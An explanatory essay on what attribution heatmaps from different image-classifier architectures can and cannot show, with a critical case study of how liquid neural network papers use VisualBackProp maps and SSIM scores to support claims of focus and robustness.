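# Comparing heatmaps from different neural network architectures: what noise and focus can and cannot show

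## What a heatmap is and what a comparison between two models claims

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" or "fire engine". These scores come without an explanation, and researchers have tried for more than a decade to provide one with heatmaps. An attribution method assigns each part of one input a number for its importance to one output of one model, and a heatmap shows those numbers as a picture. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) evaluated 23 attribution methods.

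Researchers also use heatmaps to compare models. When they propose a new architecture (a new way of arranging a network's layers), they may show heatmaps from the old and new networks side by side and conclude that the new one is less noisy or attends more closely to the relevant parts of the image. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the heatmaps were made and what "attends more closely" means.

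### Three families of network

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map, and the next layer's filters run over those grids. The grids usually shrink in later layers, while each cell depends on a larger area of the image. The last layers turn the final grids into class scores. VGG-16, AlexNet and the ResNet family are all convolutional networks.

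A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches and turning each patch into a vector, its token. It adds one more token, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer a step known as self-attention then updates each token with a weighted mixture of all of them:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three learned transformations of the tokens, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the vectors in $K$. The softmax turns each row of $QK^{\top}$ into positive numbers that add up to one, called attention weights. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a small transformer on maps of semiconductor wafers. It split each 64 × 64 image into 256 patches and passed them through 12 such layers. The Swin transformer, a later design, restricts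 attention to local windows and gradually merges patches, so it ends with a spatial grid much as a convolutional network does. It has no class token.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a running state forward. In image work, it usually follows a convolutional network and generates a caption or processes a question about the picture. Heatmaps for these combined models tend to come from the convolutional part. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) produced heatmaps this way for a captioning model built from VGG-16 and an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network.

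### How the main methods compute their scores

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that a network gives to class $c$ on image $x$. If that score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would be a fair measure of the pixel's importance. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this idea over to deep networks. Close to any one image, a weighted sum approximates the score, and its weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The plain gradient map takes their absolute values and keeps the largest across the colour channels $k$:

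$$M_i(x)=\max_k\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\right|$$

A gradient heatmap measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each input, which can differ from how important that input is. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and $x$ gets no credit, even though it is the only input.

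Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. However, the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor in front of the integral is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels score zero even if the network uses them.

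SmoothGrad deals with a different trouble. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the derivative for a single pixel could swing widely between two images that no person could tell apart, even though the network classified both correctly. They proposed averaging the gradient map $\partial S_c/\partial x$ over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\epsilon_j)}{\partial x},\qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

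Past about 50 copies they noticed little further change in the pictures. They chose the amount of noise by eye.

Grad-CAM works from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer and never goes down to the pixels. For each feature map $A^k$ it averages the gradient of the class score over the grid's $Z$ cells, uses that average as a weight, and adds the maps up:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

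The ReLU discards evidence against the class. In VGG-16 the result is a 14 × 14 grid of numbers, which is the map's native resolution. Software enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, so the smooth blob on the page is interpolated from 196 values.

Transformers have a method of their own. Attention rollout comes from work on language, where Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, wanted to trace attention weights in the upper layers back to the input. They average the weights $W_l$ of layer $l$ over its heads (the parallel sets of attention weights within a layer), mix in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the shortcut that carries each token's old vector past the attention step, and multiply the layers together:

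$$R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1,\qquad A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I$$

In a vision transformer, the row of $R$ for the class token becomes the heatmap. The formula contains no class score, so rollout is class-agnostic, as *AtMan* (2023) points out. A photograph of a cat beside a dog therefore yields the same map for "cat" and "dog". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats $R$ as a summary of how attention passes information along, and explicitly not as the exact evolution of the transformer's internal states.

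Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands it back down, layer by layer, so that the total never changes. In the basic version that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out, neuron $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ to each neuron $i$ below it in proportion to what $i$ contributed:

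$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight on the connection. The fraction breaks down when the denominator reaches zero, so people add stabilising terms and often use different rules in different layers, as in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*. Bach and colleagues are explicit that they define a set of constraints which several algorithms can meet. Two maps with the label "LRP" may therefore come from different computations.

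The remaining methods leave the inside of the network alone. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers portions of the image and records what happens to the output. RISE does this at random and in bulk. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by many random masks $m_j$, coarse grids that they enlarge to image size, and weight each mask by the score that survives it:

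$$M_i(x)=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[m]}\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_c(x\odot m_j)\,m_{j,i}$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that this is the average score over the trials in which pixel $i$ stayed visible, if we ignore the soft edges of the masks. The calculation needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it runs the same way on any architecture.

### Model, method, input, rendering

The picture in a paper is thus the product of four things. With $f$ for the model, $a$ for the attribution method, $x$ for the input (and $c$ for the output in question) and $r$ for the rendering, meaning the steps that turn raw scores into a coloured image,

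$$H=r\big(a(f,x,c)\big)$$

Two pictures can differ because any of these four things differs. To attribute the difference to $f$, a researcher has to hold the other three fixed or show that they could not have caused it.

Two networks can be given the same photograph and still produce maps that explain different outputs. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, computes each map for the class the network itself ranked first. That is a reasonable rule for a benchmark, but when two networks disagree about the photograph, one map may explain "cow" and the other "horse". Rendering is easy to hold fixed in principle. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. Smilkov and colleagues warn that such choices can greatly affect the impression a picture leaves.

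The heatmap method is harder to keep the same across architectures. Rollout needs attention weights and a class token, so it cannot be applied to a convolutional network, and Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one of their seven transformers. Researchers often give each network the method that suits it, but then both the network and the method differ. Jia and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They scored heatmaps by how fast the network's output falls as the brightest parts are deleted first, with lower scores being better. A plain vision transformer with rollout scored 0.211, while three other networks with Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they used RISE on all four networks, every score was around 0.1, so most of the gap had come from the pairing of network and method.

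Two heatmaps can carry the same method name but come from different procedures. Grad-CAM uses the activations and gradients at a chosen layer, and Nishankar and colleagues choose the final feature map for most networks. For the plain vision transformer they use an earlier point, because only the class token feeds the classification and the final patch tokens therefore receive no gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks with identical outputs on every possible image should have identical attributions, even if their internals differ. They call this requirement implementation invariance. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad meet it, but relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, a related method, do not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that when a method fails the requirement, its scores may carry information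 about the architecture. Grad-CAM and rollout seem to have the same problem, since both use internal layers, which can differ between equivalent networks. With a method that fails the requirement, two architectures can therefore produce different heatmaps even when they behave identically.

If the method is invariant and the input and rendering match, a difference between the maps reflects a difference between the functions that the two networks compute, though that difference may be uninteresting. For example, the small-scale swings that Smilkov and colleagues found in the gradient are real features of the function, but they had no bearing on the class that the network chose.

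The heatmap still depends on the model. Hesse and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 and found a mean absolute difference of 0.193. The difference between each network and a lightly retrained copy of itself was 0.047 for the ResNet and 0.039 for the VGG. Changing the network therefore changed the map much more than a little extra training did. But this measure doesn't show whether the maps differ because the networks use different information.

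### "Attends to the salient parts more"

Some of the confusion arises because "attention" has several meanings. Inside a transformer, it means the weights in the softmax formula above, which set how much of each token goes into the update of another. In a caption, "the model attends to the dog" usually means that the heatmap is bright on the dog, and people write this even about convolutional networks that have no attention weights. Some convolutional networks do contain modules called attention, such as the ResNet that Jia and colleagues tested, where the module is a set of learned gates that scale its feature maps up or down. "Human attention" can mean where people looked. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps of where people looked with Grad-CAM maps from a question-answering model that had no attention mechanism, using 1,374 pairs of question and image. The rank correlation was 0.136,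 where random maps would get zero.

Raw attention weights are a poor guide to importance. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and estimated each word's importance by blanking it out and recording the change in the predicted probability. The class token's raw attention weights correlated with those estimates at 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Rollout did better in the last layer, at 0.71. On a larger pretrained language model, where they used gradients to estimate importance, no version of attention had a correlation above 0.14.

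Even once the meaning of "attends" is settled, "model A attends to the salient parts more than model B" can mean at least three things.

The comparison can mean that model A's map is more focused than model B's, with most of its score in a small area, wherever that area is. Focus can change even when the model does not. Abnar and Zuidema used attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes, and got more diffuse maps than rollout gave for the same network. Rollout's sharper maps were no more accurate. In the third layer, their correlation with the blanking estimates was 0.51, compared with 0.70 for flow.

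It can mean that A's map overlaps more with what people have marked as the object, in which case "salient" means salient to the person who marked it. This is localisation, and one way to score it is the pointing game, which checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside the marked object.

Or it can mean that A relies more on those parts, so that changing them would change its output more. This reliance is a fact about the model, and in principle one could establish it without a heatmap. It is presumably what most readers take the sentence to mean.

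Classifiers can give the same probability for a label and still have very different heatmaps. Suppose a photograph of a cow in a field is divided into 100 squares, and the cow fills 30 of them. Three classifiers each give "cow" a probability of 0.90. Classifier A's heatmap has one hot spot on the grass by the cow's hooves, B's covers the cow evenly, and C's is speckled across the whole photograph.

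| Classifier | Share of score in the four brightest squares | Share of score on the cow | Fall in the probability of "cow" after greying out the cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 0.30 |
| B | 11% | 80% | 0.20 |
| C | 5% | 35% | 0.80 |

A is best on focus, B on localisation and C on reliance. Ordinary causes can produce this result. In B's training data, cows may nearly always have stood in pasture, so that pasture alone is enough for a high score and hiding the cow lowers it only slightly. C's gradient may vary sharply from pixel to pixel, which makes its map noisy, even though its output depends almost entirely on the cow. Anyone shown only the maps of B and C would pick B as the model that "looks at the cow", although C relies on the cow more.

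Even when a heatmap falls on the right object, the network may be relying on the wrong features of it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, and the Grad-CAM maps fell on faces and hairstyles. Those are parts of the person, so the maps would have scored well against an outline of the person. But the network had learned to sort by gender, because 78% of the doctors in its training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images and retrained the network, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The heatmaps were useful because they suggested the bias, but it took retraining to confirm it.

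### Why there is no answer key

All this matters more because nobody can check a heatmap against the truth for a network trained on ordinary photographs. The correct map would mark what the network uses, which is what the heatmap was made to find out. Smilkov and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for judging such maps quantitatively. They also acknowledge that the speckle in gradient maps might reflect how the network really classifies, or might come from something more superficial.

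Outlines drawn by people can't establish whether a heatmap is correct, because they record where the object is, not what the network used. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road, a correct map has to mark the road, which lowers its score against the car's outline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe an image of a butterfly on a leaf in which Integrated Gradients marked some of the leaf. That could be a fault in the network, a fault in the method, or an accurate report. They write that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model from faults in the method and from artefacts of altering the image, so they turned to axioms.

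Every weight in a neural network can be read, but that does not settle what its heatmap should show. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, and Hesse and colleagues likewise take the exact explanation to be the model itself. A heatmap reduces that description to one number per pixel, and there is more than one defensible way to do so. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a transparent function, $\min(x_1,x_2)$. When the inputs move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, the input that determines the minimum. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which one could switch the inputs on, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either method seems somewhat subjective. Since two reasonable methods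 can disagree about a function of two variables, complete knowledge of a large network would not single out one correct heatmap for it either.

People can only measure how far one output moves when they change one part of one image in a particular way. Hesse and colleagues do this patch by patch and score heatmaps against the result. They rightly put "ground-truth" in quotation marks when they describe this standard, since the measurements depend on deleting a single patch at a time and on what replaces it.

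## Claims made from pictures, and how well people read them

Because there is no known correct heatmap to check against, authors often print heatmaps from several networks side by side and let the reader judge. For example, researchers in Vienna and at MIT have compared neural circuit policies, also known as liquid networks, with rival networks since 2020, using the same heatmap method. They have also measured how well the networks drive and fly.

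A neural circuit policy is a small recurrent network that steers a vehicle. A convolutional head reduces each camera frame to a list of features, and the recurrent neurons turn those features into a steering command. The designers took ideas for the sparse, four-layer wiring from the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The neurons follow an equation of their own. In an ordinary continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), the state $x$ of a neuron decays at a fixed rate $1/\tau$ while a learned function $f$ pushes it up or down. In a liquid time-constant (LTC) neuron, $f$ also enters the decay rate:

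$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\Big[\frac{1}{\tau}+f(x,I)\Big]x+f(x,I)\,A$$

$I$ is the input and $A$ is a learned constant. The input changes how quickly the neuron forgets, so its time constant is called "liquid".

### The claims

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, trained networks to keep a car in its lane. They compared their controller, which had 19 neurons and 253 synapses and used 32 features, with a plain convolutional network, an LSTM and a CT-RNN. They made the heatmaps with VisualBackProp, and the supplement contains sixteen driving videos, one for each network at each of four levels of camera noise. In the abstract, they claim "superior generalizability, interpretability and robustness" over much larger black-box systems. Hasani was more specific in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020),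 saying that the networks focus on "the curbside and the horizon" and that this behaviour is "unique among artificial intelligence systems".

A year later, in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021) trained simulated drones to reach a red cube, chase a moving target and "hike" along a series of markers. They compared neural circuit policies with an LSTM and two other continuous-time designs, the ODE-RNN and the CT-GRU, and also tested a plain convolutional network. They show VisualBackProp heatmaps in three figures, but the main text does not score them over any larger set of frames. They still claim in the captions that neural circuit policies are "the only models that can capture the causal structure of the tasks". MIT CSAIL's *These neural networks know what they're doing* described "very focused attention on the true causal structure"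 to the public.

The most recent comparison, *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026), returns to lane keeping and varies the neurons themselves. Farsang and Grosu tested nine types of recurrent network, each with 19 fully connected neurons behind a convolutional head of the same structure. Three were standard gated networks (LSTM, GRU and MGU). The other six were biologically inspired and included their favoured design, the liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance network (LRC). They show VisualBackProp maps for one summer frame and one winter frame, each clean and at two levels of added noise. From these they conclude that the LSTM takes irrelevant parts of the image into account in summer, and that all three gated networks do so in winter. They credit the LRC that has a separate activation function for each synapse with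 "an even more focused attention".

The word "causal" in the drone paper rests partly on a proof. Vorbach and colleagues show that the LTC equation has a unique solution and contains terms through which inputs alter how the neurons act on one another. It therefore belongs to a family of equations that brain researchers call dynamic causal models. This property belongs to the recurrent neurons and would hold whichever pixels the convolutional head picked up. One version of the paper also says that only the LTC-based models complete the tasks "by capturing the true causation of the tasks during learning". The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, keeps the sentence but omits the quoted words.

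It is also unclear which part of a road scene is relevant. In 2020 Hasani praised attention to the kerb. In a talk the next year, *Liquid Neural Networks*, Hasani (2021) faulted the plain convolutional network because its map lit up the sides of the road, whereas a driver looks at the road ahead. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) reported that the maps moved from the road in summer to its edges in winter, and counted both as relevant. Each judgement is defensible, since a kerb is different from a verge and snow may hide everything except the edges. But if researchers decide what is relevant after seeing the maps, almost any tidy map can pass. In a fair test, researchers would mark the relevant region on each frame beforehand.

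### How VisualBackProp works

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), a team at NVIDIA and New York University that built convolutional networks for steering cars, wanted a debugging tool fast enough to run while the car was moving. Their method, *VisualBackProp*, is based on the intuition that deeper layers discard what doesn't matter to the output but also lose resolution. It therefore takes the location of the important regions from the deep layers and the fine detail from the shallow ones.

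It runs as follows:

1. Pass the image through the network as usual and keep the feature maps after each ReLU.
2. In every convolutional layer $l$, average the feature maps into a single grid $\bar A_l$.
3. Start with the grid of the last convolutional layer, $m_L=\bar A_L$.
4. Enlarge it to the size of the grid below and multiply the two cell by cell.
5. Repeat down to the input, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

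Written as a formula, steps 3 to 5 are

$$m_{l-1}=U(m_l)\odot\bar A_{l-1}$$

where $U$ is the enlargement, a deconvolution with every weight set to 1 and every bias to 0. A pixel ends up bright only if the averaged activations above it are high in layer after layer. Multiplication is a severe filter, and it helps to explain why the maps look so clean.

The starting grid can be very coarse. In one of Bojarski and colleagues' steering networks, the last convolutional layer represents a 640 × 135 image as a grid one cell high and 17 cells wide. This grid contains horizontal but no vertical position information, so all the vertical detail in the finished map comes from the shallower layers.

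Bojarski and colleagues also worked out what the numbers mean. They treat the network as a system of pipes through which each pixel's value $\gamma(X)$ flows towards the last convolutional layer. The contribution of pixel $X$ is then a sum over all paths $P$ from that pixel:

$$\phi(X)=\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}\frac{a_e\,w_e}{a_e+b_e}$$

Here $w_e$ is the weight on a connection, and $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the activation and bias of the neuron it leads to. VisualBackProp computes something simpler:

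$$\phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(X)=c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}a_e$$

Bojarski and colleagues argue that dropping the weights from the formula makes little difference when the filters are small. They leave to future work how closely the two formulas agree in ranking pixels.

Both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer. The steering networks in the paper have three more layers, which turn the features into an angle, and VisualBackProp uses none of them. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) casts doubt on whether the map truly shows the region behind an ordinary convolutional network's output, because the method ignores the fully connected layers.

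A feature's brightness in a VisualBackProp heatmap can differ greatly from its effect on the steering. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps. One responds to the road edge with a value of 1, and the other responds to trees with a value of 3. The later layers multiply the first by a large weight and the second by zero, so the trees have no effect on the steering. VisualBackProp first averages the two maps, so the trees start out three times as bright as the road edge.

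### What it can show about recurrent networks

The liquid network studies compare recurrent networks, but VisualBackProp skips that part of the model. A driving network can be written as $g(h(x))$, where $x$ is the input frame, $h$ is the convolutional head and $g$ is the recurrent network behind it. The heatmap depends only on $h$ and $x$. Replacing the 19 neurons of a trained neural circuit policy with random ones would not change the heatmap for a given frame, even though the network could no longer keep the car on the road.

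VisualBackProp also gives the same map for a frame regardless of which frames came before it, so the map doesn't show the recurrent network's memory of earlier frames. That memory matters most when something blocks the drone's view of its target.

The differences between the maps are still real. During training, error signals pass back through the recurrent network into the head, so different recurrent networks can lead identical heads to respond to different things. Farsang and Grosu say this in an appendix, and Hasani made the same point in his talk when he described the recurrent part as a prior on what the convolutional layers learn. This is a reasonable hypothesis. The pictures can support the claim that a head trained with LTC neurons responded more strongly to the road than one trained with an LSTM, but they can't show whether the neurons used those responses.

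Even the modest version of the claim needs a control, because two heads can turn out different when only their random starting weights differ. Farsang and Grosu trained each network three times and averaged the numerical scores. The printed maps show only one example per network in each condition, so the reader cannot see how much a map varies from run to run.

Bojarski and colleagues compared VisualBackProp by eye with layer-wise relevance propagation and found that it produced very similar maps about twelve times faster (2.0 milliseconds against 24.6). They note in a footnote that no standard measure exists for the quality of such methods. Their pictures are also relevant to Hasani's word "unique", because by 2016 they had published maps from an ordinary convolutional network that highlighted the lane markings, and they listed the edges of the road among the reasonable cues for such a network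 to use.

### Scoring heatmaps under noise

The liquid network papers do put one number on their heatmaps. They add random noise to the camera image, make a second heatmap, and compare it with the heatmap for the clean image using the structural similarity index, or SSIM. Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli introduced the index in 2004 to measure how badly an image had degraded. For matching windows $x$ and $y$ from the two images, it is

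$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The means $\mu$ compare brightness. The variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ compare contrast and structure, and the small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The score is usually averaged over all windows. Identical images score 1.

Farsang and Grosu computed the index for 1,600 pairs of maps per season, which is a far better basis than one frame. The LRC networks scored closest to 1. In earlier work, Farsang and colleagues found that LTC neurons in the sparse wiring scored highest, and concluded that this network extracts nearly identical information from clean and noisy images.

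But the index compares each network's map only with another map from the same network, so it measures stability. A head that highlighted the same patch of sky in every frame would produce identical clean and noisy maps and score a perfect 1. In his talk, Hasani described a milder, real example, a plain convolutional network whose attention was consistently in the wrong place.

Mostly dark maps have an advantage too. Suppose 90% of the windows are black in both the clean and the noisy map, and the rest match badly, with an index of 0.3. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. A map with detail everywhere that matched equally badly would score 0.3. VisualBackProp's repeated multiplication tends to produce dark backgrounds, so some of its apparent robustness could be its focus counted again.

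Stable heatmaps would still be useful if they went with stable driving, and Farsang and colleagues' crash rates allow a rough check. Under the heavier noise, the LTC network in the sparse wiring, which had the most stable maps, left the road in 11% of summer runs and 1% of winter runs. A larger sparse network with CT-RNN neurons left the road in 5% and 3%. With 125 runs per season, the summer gap is about eight crashes. The two networks are close, and ranking them by heatmap stability doesn't show which drives more safely.

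### The case that needs no heatmaps

How these networks drive is better evidence for them than their heatmaps. Lechner and colleagues report that the LSTM scored best in the passive test, where a network predicts steering from recorded footage, but failed to drive properly under disturbances. A 19-neuron controller that keeps its lane in those conditions is an achievement regardless of its heatmap.

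Farsang and colleagues give the clearest result on wiring. They ran five types of network in a simulator built from real driving footage. Four of the five never left the road on clean images or under moderate noise. The exception was a fully connected CT-RNN with 64 neurons, which crashed in 68% of summer runs and 25% of winter runs under the heavier noise. A sparsely wired network with 64 of the same neurons crashed in 5% of summer runs and 3% of winter runs. The gap is far too large to be luck, but the fully connected version also had more than four times as many parameters, so size could explain some of the difference as well as wiring.

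There is also evidence about interpretability from the recurrent part of the network, which VisualBackProp cannot show, rather than from the convolutional head. Farsang and Grosu correlated the activity of each recurrent neuron with the course of the road. The average absolute correlation for their best network was about 0.65 in summer and 0.77 in winter, while the three standard gated networks reached 0.45 at most. The small liquid network therefore has neurons that clearly track the bends.

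For the drones, Vorbach and colleagues counted successes over 50 runs in each condition. These are some of their results:

| Network | Fixed target, clear | Fixed target, heavy rain | Moving target, clear | Moving target, fog | Hiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy | 48% | 60% | 78% | 52% | 30% |
| CT-GRU | 40% | 32% | 38% | 36% | 0% |
| LSTM | 24% | 4% | 66% | 62% | 2% |
| ODE-RNN | 18% | 2% | 52% | 42% | 4% |
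| Plain convolutional network | 36% | 2% | 50% | 42% | 0% |

The neural circuit policy came first in eight of the ten test conditions, but some of the margins are small. With 50 runs each, the difference between 48% and 40% is smaller than its standard error of about 10 points. The leads in hiking and in heavy rain with a fixed target are hard to dismiss, at about three standard errors or more.

These results only partly support the heatmaps. When the drones chased a moving target in clear weather, the CT-GRU did worst, and Vorbach and colleagues had observed that its maps missed the target. With a fixed target, the results don't match the maps. They write that none of the rivals' maps showed attention to the cube, yet the CT-GRU reached it in 40% of clear runs, and in light rain it beat the neural circuit policy by 60% to 52%. They had put the cube in a random free spot, usually within view.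 Flying straight ahead might sometimes be enough, but a network that didn't respond to the cube would be unlikely to reach it that often. It seems more likely that the CT-GRU did use the cube and the heatmap failed to show it.

Farsang and Grosu's study of driving networks found something similar. The LSTM, whose map was supposedly distracted, had a validation loss of 0.145, compared with 0.139 and 0.142 for the two LRC networks. When the loss gave more weight to sharp turns, all three scored 0.011. The study reports no crash rates, so it doesn't show that the LSTM's scattered attention led to more crashes.

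The performance results show that some of these designs cope better with noise, rain and long tasks. The heatmaps suggest a plausible reason, which is that these designs rely on the right parts of the image, but this remains a hypothesis until someone changes the roadside or hides the cube and measures the effect on steering.

### Which pictures reach the page

A printed figure can show only a few of the thousands of frames in a driving video. Hasani said that the LSTM's attention map was good most of the time, but that it was scattered if he stopped the video at certain moments when the shading was bad. Genuine stills from the same video could therefore give opposite impressions of the LSTM, depending on which moments were chosen.

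Suppose nine networks had equally good maps overall, so that each looked best on one frame in nine. Any given network would then look best on about 178 of 1,600 frames. An author could easily find frames that favored one network, whether to flatter it or merely to show a "clear" example. If one frame were instead drawn at random from each season, a given network would look best on each with probability 1/9 and on both with probability 1/81. Two random frames can therefore provide more evidence than twenty selected ones. Farsang and Grosu do not describe how they picked their two frames.

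Bojarski and colleagues handled this somewhat better. They printed the steering error next to each map and included failures. In one frame the network was wrong by more than 20 degrees, and they note that the map highlighted a poor cue. In three other frames the maps highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings, and the errors were 7.72, 0.72 and 3.17 degrees. Showing only good-looking maps would have hidden the fact that an odd-looking map can accompany quite accurate steering.

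Papers often rely on a few pictures. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers that had introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences. One in three evaluated the method only with anecdotal examples, and one in five tested it with users. The survey included only papers whose main subject was explanation. Researchers who use a heatmap to recommend a new architecture have less reason to test the heatmap carefully.

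### What viewers conclude

Even if the pictures were better selected, readers would still have to judge them by eye. Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) tested that judgement directly in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced the TCAV method. They needed to know what the network relied on, so they built a dataset of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption printed inside every picture. In some versions the caption always named the right class, and in others a random word often replaced it. A network trained on these images could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or both.

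To find out whether the networks were using the object or the caption, researchers tested them on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the object. The test is only approximate, because removing the caption also makes the picture unlike those in training.

Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each completed six tasks about a single network. In each task they saw four images with their heatmaps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network, and how confident they felt. With the heatmaps, they reached the correct answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the taxi images, the network relied more on the object than the caption. But viewers thought the caption mattered more when the training captions had been reliable, and saw no difference in importance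 when the captions had been random. People felt very sure about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

Readers do something similar with a driving heatmap when they look at two regions, say the road and the roadside, and decide from the brightness which one influences the network's output. The study tested gradient-based maps on lay viewers with an unusual set of images, so the 52% figure won't carry over to every method or to experts. Still, the viewers judged only one network at a time, and a reader comparing two networks has to make that judgement twice and then trust the difference.

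Later studies gave people other tasks, with mixed results. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen, 2021) had people work with an image classifier and decide whether to accept its labels. Heatmaps helped no more than showing people similar images from the training set. When telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. The usual automatic scores for heatmaps were also poor predictors of how well people and the classifier did together.

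*HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes, using four methods, including Grad-CAM, and nearly a thousand participants. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they used the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These results suggest that a heatmap can make a wrong answer look well founded.

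The most encouraging results come from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), which tested with 1,150 participants whether seeing heatmaps helped people predict what a network would do with new images. Heatmaps helped when the network had learned a simple shortcut, telling huskies from wolves by the background. They also helped in a leaf-classification task, where the network used features that most people wouldn't know to look for. On a harder set of ordinary photographs, none of the methods tested helped more than seeing no explanation.

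Heatmaps seem to help people most when a network relies on one conspicuous feature across many images, as the doctor-and-nurse classifier did with hairstyles. Colin and colleagues also let participants learn from many examples and then checked their predictions. A reader who sees two frames from nine driving networks has neither many examples to learn from nor a check on their predictions.

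## Why architectures produce different-looking heatmaps

A convolutional network and a transformer can rely on the same regions of a photograph and still produce heatmaps that look nothing alike, because the architecture itself affects how a heatmap looks. This is less of a concern in Farsang and Grosu's comparison, where all nine recurrent networks had convolutional heads of the same structure in front of them.

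### Grids and patches

On a ResNet-50 or a Swin transformer, Grad-CAM produces a 7 × 7 grid of 49 numbers. In the enlarged 224 × 224 picture, each number covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. A plain gradient map of the same image has a separate value for each of its 50,176 pixels. Interpolating between 49 values can't produce fine speckle, so the Grad-CAM picture looks smooth however erratic the network is.

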